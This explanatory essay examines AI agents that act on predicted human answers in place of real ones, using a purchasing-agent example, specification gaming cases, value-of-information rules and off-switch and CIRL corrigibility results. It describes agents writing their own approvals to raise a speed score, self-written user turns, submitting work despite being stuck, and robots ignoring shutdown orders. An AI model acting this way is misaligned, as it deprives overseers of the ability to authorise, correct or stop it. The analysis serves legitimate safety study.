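# When AI systems replace human input with predictions of it

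## What it means to replace a person's answer with a prediction

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as writing code, sending messages or spending money. Many of them have to stop at certain points and wait for a person. Suppose a company uses an agent to find suppliers, compare prices and prepare orders, and a manager must approve each order before the agent places it. The company scores the agent on how many orders it completes per hour. The manager answers some requests within a minute and others after lunch, and an order doesn't count toward the score while it waits. The manager also approves nearly every order, so after enough of them the agent can predict the answer fairly well. A version of the agent that writes "approved" on the order form on its own scores higher than one that waits for the manager. If the company keeps training the agent to raise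 its score, it will tend to end up with the version that doesn't wait.

The manager's yes or no is *human input*, which is anything a person supplies that a system should act on, such as an instruction, answer, approval, refusal or rating. *Predicted input* is the system's forecast of what the person would say if asked. *Substitution* means acting on predicted input when the task called for the person's own input.

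An agent that forecasts the manager's objections, improves the order accordingly and then asks anyway has not replaced the manager's answer. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to work roughly like this. It drafts a response, predicts the user's reply, and revises until it predicts a satisfied reply or runs out of revisions. The user then sees the draft and can still object to it. On a collaborative mathematics task, this raised accuracy to 79.6%, from 74.1% with plain reinforcement learning. Training on the prediction task also cut the number of replies the user had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. The "user" in these experiments was a second language model, so the figures show how much forecasting can help when the user is fairly predictable, and real managers may be less so.

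### Two proxies in one task

Orders per hour is a *throughput objective*, a score that rises with the number or speed of completed tasks. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designer wants. The company wants to buy useful things at fair prices within its budget, which is much harder to measure than orders per hour.

Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, reported a collection of about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top and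 earned the reward without any stacking. The purchasing agent can treat the approval rule the same way if the ordering software checks only that the approval field contains a yes, because a yes from any source would pass that check.

In another case from the same post, a simulated robot hand trained on people's ratings to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping it. The evaluator saw something misleading but still looked and gave a rating, whereas the manager whose answer the agent fills in never sees the order.

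The forecast is the other proxy in the example. It stands for the manager's answer, as orders per hour stands for good purchasing, and either proxy can fail without the other. If the agent waited for the manager's real answers, it could still raise its score by splitting one order for forty chairs into forty orders, or by favouring whatever the manager tends to approve quickly. If the score measured good purchasing perfectly but the agent still relied on the forecast, it would buy the wrong thing whenever it forecast a yes and the manager would have said no, for example because the manager knows that the department moves out next month. The company's actual arrangement has both faults, because relying on the forecast raises the agent's score and the score doesn't account for wrong forecasts.

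The complaint about the score can be stated formally. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues under which a proxy is "unhackable" if no change in behavior that raises its expected value lowers the expected value of the true objective. Orders per hour fails this test if the guessing agent completes more orders than the waiting agent but buys worse. Most scores in practical use would probably fail it too. The purchasing agent also fits two categories that the paper separates, specification gaming and "proxy optimization", and one of the paper's examples of the latter is speed over safety. Elsewhere, though, the paper uses specification gaming as another name for the whole family.

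### Three forms of substitution

Sometimes people replace answers with predictions deliberately. The company might decide that a predicted yes is good enough for routine orders, because the manager's time is expensive and the answers come slowly. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a general case for this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In that design, called *counterfactual oversight*, the system consults a person on a tiny random share of decisions (0.001% in the essay's example) and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have told it. The agent in Arbital's *Approval-directed agents* chooses its actions by estimating the rating a person would give each one. More recent work applies the idea to permissions. The system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts whether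 a user would let an agent have certain data, and its designers want a full version to go back to the user when the prediction is uncertain or wrong. Commercial products have moved in this direction too. The "auto mode" of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks, and staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic uses it.

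In the purchasing example, nobody planned to replace the manager's answer with a prediction. The company's rule requires that answer, but its scoring rewards the agent for proceeding without it. That reward can take effect through training or through instructions. A prompt that tells the agent to clear the queue by noon and not to come back with questions pushes toward the same behaviour, even in a model that never trained on purchasing. This rewarded form is harder to notice than the planned one because a log full of approvals looks the same whether the manager or the agent wrote them.

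A system can also mistake its own words for the person's. A language model produces output by continuing a single running text, in which markers show who is speaking. After the line "Shall I place this order?" a likely continuation is "Yes, go ahead." If the model writes that line and the system then treats it as the manager's message, the result is a *self-written user turn*. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes coding agents doing this, including one that attributed to the user its own question about whether to commit its work. Dwyer argues that the fault differs in kind from hallucination and from lax permissions. The difference from lax permissions matters because a rule that says "get approval first" does not stop an agent whose transcript already contains an approval. The cause is less clear. Dwyer suspected the harness, the software around the model that labels and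 passes on messages, but readers reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models.

The forms can mix. A company might allow predicted approval for small orders only, and an agent scored on throughput might then learn to describe more and more orders as small.

### Disobedience and interpretation

If the manager refuses an order for a coffee machine and the agent buys it anyway, the agent is disobeying. In substitution, the agent acts on a prediction of an answer the manager never gave. Developers report these faults under different names. In the 2026 system card (the report on tests and risks that accompanies a model's release) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions ignoring explicit constraints, hallucinating inputs, and overstating what the user had authorised. Overstatement falls between disobedience and substitution. If the manager approves ten chairs and the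 agent treats that as approval to buy forty, the manager did authorise ten, but the agent only guessed that the approval covered the other thirty.

Interpretation is harder to separate from substitution, because every instruction leaves something out. A manager who writes "more paper, the usual" has not named a brand or a quantity, and an agent that looks up the last order does what a clerk would do. Developers ask their models to fill in such gaps. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask when the ambiguity is genuine, and it treats needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in details while carefully controlling side effects in the world.

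The difference depends on whether the task called for the person's own input. A task calls for it when a rule reserves the decision for the person, as the company's rule does for every order, or when the agent lacks a fact that it cannot work out from what it has. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on the second case. Agents received partial or contradictory task descriptions and could ask questions, and a question about the missing requirement returned the full original task. In failures that the researchers inspected, an agent chose a different box from the one it had chosen with the full description, without asking for the sorting rule that determined the right box. The agent was not obliged to ask, but it needed the answer and acted on a guess instead.

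Some cases involve both inference and substitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant inferred the wrong meaning from the request. If it was also required to get confirmation before deleting anything, it substituted a prediction for the user's answer.

### What a person's answer does

An answer from the manager can inform the agent, authorise the order, and test the agent's understanding of the manager. A prediction may serve one of these purposes well and another badly or not at all, so it helps to consider them separately. Human input could have other purposes too. Legal scholars have pointed out that "a human in the loop" can refer to many different roles. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sets out these roles so that regulators can choose among them instead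 of adding a person without specifying a role.

The simplest job of a person's answer is to inform. The manager may know that the budget is frozen or that the supplier is about to close. *SpeakRL* (2025), a study that trains models to ask clarifying questions, argues for asking on this basis, since early questions reduce uncertainty about the task and prevent later failures. A prediction can supply some of this information, because much of what a manager would say follows from earlier orders and stated preferences, but it adds no new facts. Zeng and colleagues gave their assistant a separate action for asking for this reason. They reasoned that when only the user has the information, predicting the reply is guessing, and revising based on the guess would make the assistant overconfident.

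A yes can also be an *authorisation*, by which a person permits something that would otherwise not be allowed. In that case it matters who gives the answer, as well as what the answer is. University of Colorado Boulder's *Purchase Reviews and Approvals* requires that a reviewer be able to evaluate a purchase independently and challenge it, and that the reviewer not report to the person who requested it. A purchasing agent's forecast of the reviewer's answer would fit poorly with these rules, because it comes from the requester.

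Guidance for agent developers often treats permission as separate from confidence. Under the escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must turn to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so an agent that is 99% sure of success still has to ask before it buys. Teaching slides from UT Austin similarly have the agent prepare the exact action and a person approve anything with significant effects. They also warn that when scheduled jobs run with nobody present, approval happens only if the developer has built a step for it. Whether a predicted yes could ever authorise anything depends on what consent is, which is disputed.

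The remaining function of a real answer is to show whether the forecast was right, which is easy to overlook because it does nothing for the current order. Arbital gives this as a reason to consult the overseer at all. Occasional real consultations provide the results that the predictor has to predict, and for a weak system they may be the only way to learn what the overseer would say. A purchasing agent that fills in every answer itself never gets this check, and in its log the manager appears to have agreed with every forecast. If the company later trains another agent on that log as a record of the manager's decisions, it will be training it on the first agent's guesses.

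## Why a score for speed favours guessing over asking

An agent that asks the manager about every order takes up the manager's time and delays purchases, but one that never asks will sometimes buy things nobody wanted. Elementary decision theory gives a rule for choosing between asking and guessing, which also shows what happens when the company scores the agent only on speed.

### The rule for asking

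Suppose the agent has an order ready. Let p be the probability that the manager would approve it, B the benefit of an order the manager wants, L the harm from one the manager doesn't want, and c the cost of asking, which covers both the manager's time and the delay. If the agent guesses yes and places the order, the company can expect pB − (1 − p)L. If the agent asks and follows the answer, it places only wanted orders, and the company can expect pB − c. The term pB appears in both, so asking is better when

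(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the *value of asking*, the expected gain from hearing the answer before acting. The agent could also guess no and drop the order, which gains and loses nothing. Asking is better than dropping the order when pB exceeds c, which is easily met when the manager approves nearly everything and the order is worth clearly more than the question costs.

Suppose an unwanted order does 100 units of harm and the agent forecasts that the manager would approve the order with probability p = 0.97. Guessing then loses 3 units on average, so the agent should ask if asking loses 1 unit and guess if asking loses 5. But at c = 5, guessing is better only when p is above 0.95, so a forecast that is a few points too high can lead to the wrong choice. If the manager in fact approves only 90% of such orders, guessing loses 10 units on average, which is 5 more per order than asking.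 The agent can't discover this by checking its forecast, because the forecast is wrong.

| | Average loss from guessing | Better choice at c = 1 | Better choice at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves 97% | 3 | Ask | Guess |
| Manager approves 90% | 10 | Ask | Ask |
| Score leaves out the harm | 0 | Guess | Guess |

The last row shows the company's actual scoring. Orders per hour doesn't penalise unwanted purchases, so L is zero in the score, and the agent does better by guessing whenever c is positive. Its forecast no longer matters, since an agent that expected the manager to refuse half the orders would still score higher by placing them all. Faster replies wouldn't fix this. Even if the manager answered instantly and c were zero, each refusal would deprive the agent of a point it would have earned by guessing, because a refused order never counts as completed.

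The rule accounts only for the information in the manager's answer. If the company also wants the manager's authorisation for its own sake, every guess has an extra penalty that doesn't shrink as p approaches 1.

Economists and statisticians worked out how to value information in this way in the 1960s, and in 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued for using decision theory to decide when software should act and when it should engage its user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form to language models. Its agent holds a set of probabilities over what the user might want. To value a question, the agent works out the value of its best action after each possible reply, averages these values according to how likely each reply is, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks the question only if the result exceeds the burden of asking.

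The rule puts the break-even confidence at 1 − c/L, so the threshold for asking should change with the stakes. A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, but a threshold of 95% is right only when an unwanted act does twenty times as much harm as asking a question. An agent that buys both pencils and servers needs more than one threshold. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing a game of guessing animals, where a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was worth 10. Across these and two tasks involving shopping and travel, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the language model supplied both the probabilities and the user's likely replies, so a model that misjudges its user will also misjudge when to ask.

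### When the score omits something people value

The company could try to fix its score by adding some of the missing considerations, such as a bonus for low prices. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect trouble as long as the score omits anything important. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The person gives a machine a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes that score.

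The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the lowest possible value is intolerable and the person's overall welfare eventually falls below any given level. The conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition, because further gains in the scored attributes add less and less value while the omitted ones keep shrinking. When both conditions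 hold, the result applies to every method of optimisation and every choice of scored attributes that leaves some out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers score only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then drops, and it eventually drops whichever two attributes they score.

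For the purchasing agent, the scarce resource is time. Time spent waiting for the manager can't be spent placing orders, so the agent can keep raising its score by spending less time on approvals until it spends none. The prediction of unlimited loss fits less well, because a spending limit caps the damage and real training stops short of complete optimisation. The early rise in welfare may be the more practical warning. An agent that stops asking about printer paper does save everyone time, and the company could take those first gains as evidence that its score is sound.

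One remedy in the paper is to make the machine hold everything outside the score constant, so that a gain in score is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when nobody can list what lies outside the score. Another remedy is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals or switch the machine off. They prove that well-chosen revisions keep producing improvements if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. The machine must also leave the person able to step in, which the off-switch game examines. A purchasing agent that writes its own approvals undermines this second remedy, because the company would have learned from the manager's refusals that the score needed changing.

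### Several agents and one busy manager

The simple rule treats c as a fixed number, but in an office c depends on how busy the manager is and how many other agents are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model that situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, with procurement as their running example. Each agent handles one purchase and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period it can search old records, which may not contain the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question, keep working in the meantime, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. The manager has a fixed probability of being available in each period and answers at most one question at a time. The company pays for each period of delay, each search, each question and each answer.

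Take an agent with no other work left. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, and Wang and colleagues prove that the agent needs to track only the number of failures. Below a certain number it should search, and once it reaches that number it should ask. After asking, it should keep searching while the manager is away as long as

q(η + w/a) > s

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η the cost of an answer, w the cost of one period's delay, a the probability that the manager is available, and s the cost of a search. A successful search saves the amount in the bracket, which covers the manager's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. In one example, the agent should ask at once if sending a question costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

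For an agent with nothing else to do, c in the simple rule is the fee for sending a question, plus the fee for answering it, plus w/a for the wait. If each fee is 1 and each period of delay adds 1, c is 4 when the manager is available half the time and 12 when the manager is available a tenth of the time. With L at 100, the confidence above which guessing scores better than asking drops from 96% to 88%. So a busier manager makes guessing reasonable on more orders, even under a score that counts the harm. A time limit on questions would cap the wait, but only by letting the agent go ahead without an answer.

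Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the manager sooner instead of searching the records first. A search uses time that the agent could spend working, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. Their proof covers a simple case, in which a single search settles whether the records hold the information and the agent has either one unit of other work or none. It also holds only for a limited range of values. In their example, the probability that the records hold the answer must be between 0.42 and 0.525. At 0.5, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has a unit of other work. When they allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the manager under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A company that rates agents more highly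 for asking fewer questions would therefore mark down some agents for asking when they should.

With several agents, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone will always pick the right question for the manager to answer first. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking, most urgent task first, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. The cost of always asking was 6% above the optimum when the manager was always available, and 60% above it when the manager was available a quarter of the time.

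None of these agents acts on a guess. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent can tell when a search has failed. The second assumption held in a small trial with language-model agents, which recognised all 91 sets of documents that contained the missing requirement and rejected all 276 that didn't. But a guess can be wrong, and the agent can't tell when it is, so nothing prompts it to search again or ask. The paper leaves guessing, with the risk of having to redo the work, to future research. If guessing were added to the model without a charge for wrong purchases, it would beat both asking and searching, because a guess supplies the missing requirement immediately and without a fee.

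### Prompts that discourage questions

Developers can push an agent toward guessing with a single instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written in 2025 for a model that OpenAI has since replaced, includes a sample prompt for developers who want more autonomy and fewer clarifying questions. It tells the agent not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, because "you can always adjust later". Instead, the agent should act on the most reasonable assumption and record it for the user to read afterwards. Following this prompt means treating L in the rule as small, which is often correct for an edit to a document but much less often for a payment.

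OpenAI allows for the difference in the same guide by recommending that a shopping agent ask for clarification at a lower level of uncertainty before using its payment tools than before using its search tool. It makes the same distinction between deleting files and searching them. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, found that GPT-5's requests for clarification slowed down long tasks, and told the model that it should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. But Cursor displays the agent's edits as proposals that the user can reject, so a person still gives a real answer, only later. A purchasing agent with the same prompt but no reject button would also work faster, but the user would have no chance to reject its purchases.

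The guide also contains a deliberately flawed prompt for a clinic's scheduling assistant. One line forbids booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, while another has the assistant assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI uses the example to show that contradictory instructions impair the model's reasoning. The purchasing agent's approval rule and its score conflict similarly.

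By mid-2026 the advice was closer to the rule. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still tells the model to favour progress over clarification, but to ask when missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. Those conditions correspond roughly to a low p and a high L. OpenAI also advises developers to reserve words like "always" and "never" for true invariants, and to use decision rules for judgement calls such as when to ask. A requirement that the manager approve every order would count as an invariant, so a prompt for the purchasing agent should state it in absolute terms.

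### Does training make models ask less?

A reward can have the same effect as a prompt, depending on what it penalises. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on ambiguous queries from a simulated user, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The assistant earned points for accuracy and lost a stated amount for each clarifying question and each word of its answer, so a question was worth asking only if it raised expected accuracy by more than the penalty. After training, the assistant adjusted its behaviour to the penalties in its prompt, including ones it had not seen before. Models given only instructions and examples failed to adjust in this way.

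Berant and colleagues also had to correct for lucky guesses. If training copies the highest-scoring conversations, it will copy some in which the assistant guessed the user's meaning and happened to be right. They therefore averaged the reward over the possible meanings of each query before choosing which sequence of actions to reinforce. A company that trains its purchasing agent on the fastest successful orders would need a similar correction.

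A reward can discourage caution even if it doesn't penalise questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a guess could never lose points, which amounts to setting L at zero. This training could cut models' refusal rate by more than 80% on problems that lacked necessary information. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point, one model declined to answer 85% of a set of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after the standard training. The smallest model hardly changed. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by a few points in most cases. These models had nobody to ask, so the experiment measures whether they admit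 ignorance, which is related to asking but easier.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, penalised wrong answers as well as questions. Their model had to work out which item in a shop a customer meant. It gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and lost 0.1 for each question. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket scores 0.9. They froze the language model that writes the questions and answers, and used this reward to train only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. This component settled on the right number of questions more consistently than models trained with two existing reinforcement-learning methods.

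*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what training for task completion does. The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model on vaguely worded software and research tasks, with a simulated user who could answer questions. They rewarded one version only for getting the task right. Its score for interacting without burdening the user changed little, falling by 1.25 points on software and rising by 2 on research, but its score for respecting users' preferences about the interaction fell by 12 points on software and 17 on research. They rewarded another version for everything except the quality of its questions, and it asked more questions that were hard for the user to answer. This may be because the rewards in those versions didn't penalise questions in general and were higher for a right solution than a wrong one. The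 experiment doesn't show what a reward for speed would do.

Newer models sometimes ask more questions than older ones. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared how people and language models handle unclear building instructions. Models trained to reason asked more questions than earlier models, which caught up when prompts made them reason step by step.

Many models answer when they should ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but almost always answer it when it comes as an ordinary question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, blame part of the problem on testing. The usual coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and check only the result, so a lucky guess about a missing requirement would score the same as asking about it. The researchers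 removed or blurred essential details in 300 software and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Models from early 2026 that solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information solved only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

Haste is a poor explanation for that drop, because the researchers had chosen details that an agent could neither look up nor plausibly guess, and an agent that didn't ask almost always failed. Some models noticed that details were missing. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a detail that was actually missing, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for the share of missing details it uncovered. The trained model asked better questions and solved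 more tasks, and training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks.

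## When uncertainty gives a system reason to wait for the answer

Trinh and colleagues got their model to ask better questions by rewarding it for them. An agent may also have a reason to ask without such a reward, if its goal is to do what the manager wants and it isn't sure what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reason exists. They were studying whether an AI system would let people switch it off, but the game describes any agent that can leave a decision to a person, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. The purchasing agent has to choose whether to do so each time it has an order ready.

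### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It is considering an action that will be worth some amount U to the human, positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot still aims at whatever is best for the human, so both players receive the same payoff. The robot can:

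- act at once without consulting the human, for a payoff of U
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0
- switch itself off, for 0

For the purchasing agent, these moves correspond to placing the order unapproved, requesting approval, and dropping the order.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait by Δ, the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

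Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets through an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. A rational human, in the paper's sense, stops every harmful action and lets every other one through. By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. This is because the robot loses nothing by waiting if the action is good, since the human lets it through, and avoids the harm if the action is bad. The result holds even for a robot that is very confident in its action.

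Suppose the agent thinks an order is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Placing the order at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the agent waits and the manager refuses exactly the bad orders, the average result is 9. Δ is therefore 4. The simple rule gives the same value for asking, since a 10% chance of losing 40 is an average loss of 4. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but if it reduced the payoff by more than 4, the agent should place the order at once.

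When the robot already knows U, the human's answer can't improve on what the robot would do anyway. By Corollary 1 in the paper, waiting is then optimal only if the human is rational. Even then, Δ is zero, so the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting. If there is any chance that the human will decide wrongly, Δ is negative.

The theorem assumes a single decision, a human who never errs, and no penalty for asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed these assumptions one at a time. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a system learns what a person wants while trying to provide it, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off.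 With 99 rounds left, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the other action, so it ignores the instruction. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An approval form for purchases likewise needs separate options for refusing one order and stopping the agent.

### A random manager and a predictable one

Theorem 1 depends on a connection between the human's answer and the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that if the robot models the human as a random event unrelated to U, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and stopping. Waiting then amounts to choosing randomly between those two options, so its expected value can't exceed that of the better one.

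In the example, a rational manager approves 90% of orders. An agent that has learned only this rate, and treats each answer as a weighted coin toss, will value waiting at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That is less than the 5 it expects from placing the order at once, and half of the 9 that waiting is really worth. The agent undervalues waiting because it doesn't expect the manager's refusals to fall on the bad orders.

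An accurate forecast also removes the reason to wait, because the answer would teach the agent nothing. Suppose the bad orders all come from one supplier, and the agent has worked out that the manager always refuses orders from that supplier. It can drop those orders, place the rest, and obtain the full 9 without asking. This agent understands exactly what a refusal means, but it already knows when one will come, so Δ is zero. If waiting carries any penalty, the agent does better not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves more generally that if communication carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about what the human wants never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

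Teaching the first agent what refusals are about would give it a reason to ask, but teaching the second agent more about the manager would only confirm that it doesn't need to. When a forecast is accurate, the company still buys the right things, so the objection to skipping the question has to be about something other than the purchases.

### Confident agents and fallible managers

Most forecasts fall between these extremes, and most managers make mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues give a formula for the value of waiting that works for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The value is the gain from good actions the person approves minus the loss from bad actions the person approves by mistake. In the example, if the manager misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad orders, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 4e. The table applies the formula at three levels of confidence, with the same stakes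 of +10 and −40.

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a manager who never errs | Δ | Error rate at which Δ falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

An agent that is 90% confident should wait for a manager's answer even if the manager is wrong 30% of the time. If the agent is 99% confident, it should not consult a manager who is wrong only 5% of the time.

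Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler an off switch. Their mathematical version assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It gives

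Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random, like a lightning strike. With the toddler, the variance is small and approval hardly depends on U, so the second term wins.

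A manager may also err in only one direction. If the manager approves every request without reading it, the bad orders go through too, so waiting is worth 5, the same as acting at once, and the agent has no reason to wait. It does have a reason to wait for a manager who reads the requests and approves most of them because most are good.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a command at each step and can carry it out or do something else. They prove that a robot which infers the person's preferences from all the commands so far, and acts on its average estimate, does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. The advantage comes from overruling the person's mistakes, so it requires some disobedience, and in the long run the robot follows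 a command only when it is the best available. This robot disobeys an answer the person has given, rather than replacing the answer with a prediction. The result is still relevant to asking, because an agent that would place the order whatever the manager replied has nothing to gain from the reply.

The proof by Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In their simulations, when the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still outperformed a blindly obedient one. An agent whose model includes price and delivery time but not the possibility of an office move is missing a relevant feature, which is the more dangerous of the two errors.

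They suggest a check for such gaps. The robot always obeys its first several orders, and records how often it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. With ten such orders, the robot did better when features were missing and ended up no worse off when none were. They advise letting robots decide when to obey in the long term, but making them err towards obedience in the meantime.

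### Certainty in the wrong place

A robot that is uncertain which situation it is in can still ignore a human's advice if its reward function is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that the −50 appears to the robot as +54. A robot with this error still gives each case the correct probability of one half, but the risky action looks better to it in both, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

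In half of the faulty cases, the action really is worth −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Letting the human order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the robot's model doesn't allow it to treat the order as evidence that the risky action is bad.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for occasions when other assurances have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can secure an average of 0.9 in the same game. That gain disappears if the robot can avoid situations in which it would receive the order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down would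 instead make even a properly working robot shut down. Carey therefore wants a small, simple module to enforce shutdown, with code that people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

Gleave replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others, and that the off-switch researchers never believed their game covered such errors. One could also widen the robot's uncertainty to include errors in its own reward function. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that calculating with so much uncertainty is intractable. Designers would have to take shortcuts, which would have to be free of mistakes. Carey's position seems stronger where an agent predicts a particular person, because the prediction is itself such a shortcut.

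In Gleave's example, if a system is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't change that belief, and the system may attribute the request to embarrassment about having plain tastes. A purchasing agent that is convinced the manager wants the cheapest chairs could likewise dismiss the manager's refusal of them. It would see no reason to ask, and little reason to listen if the manager objected unprompted.

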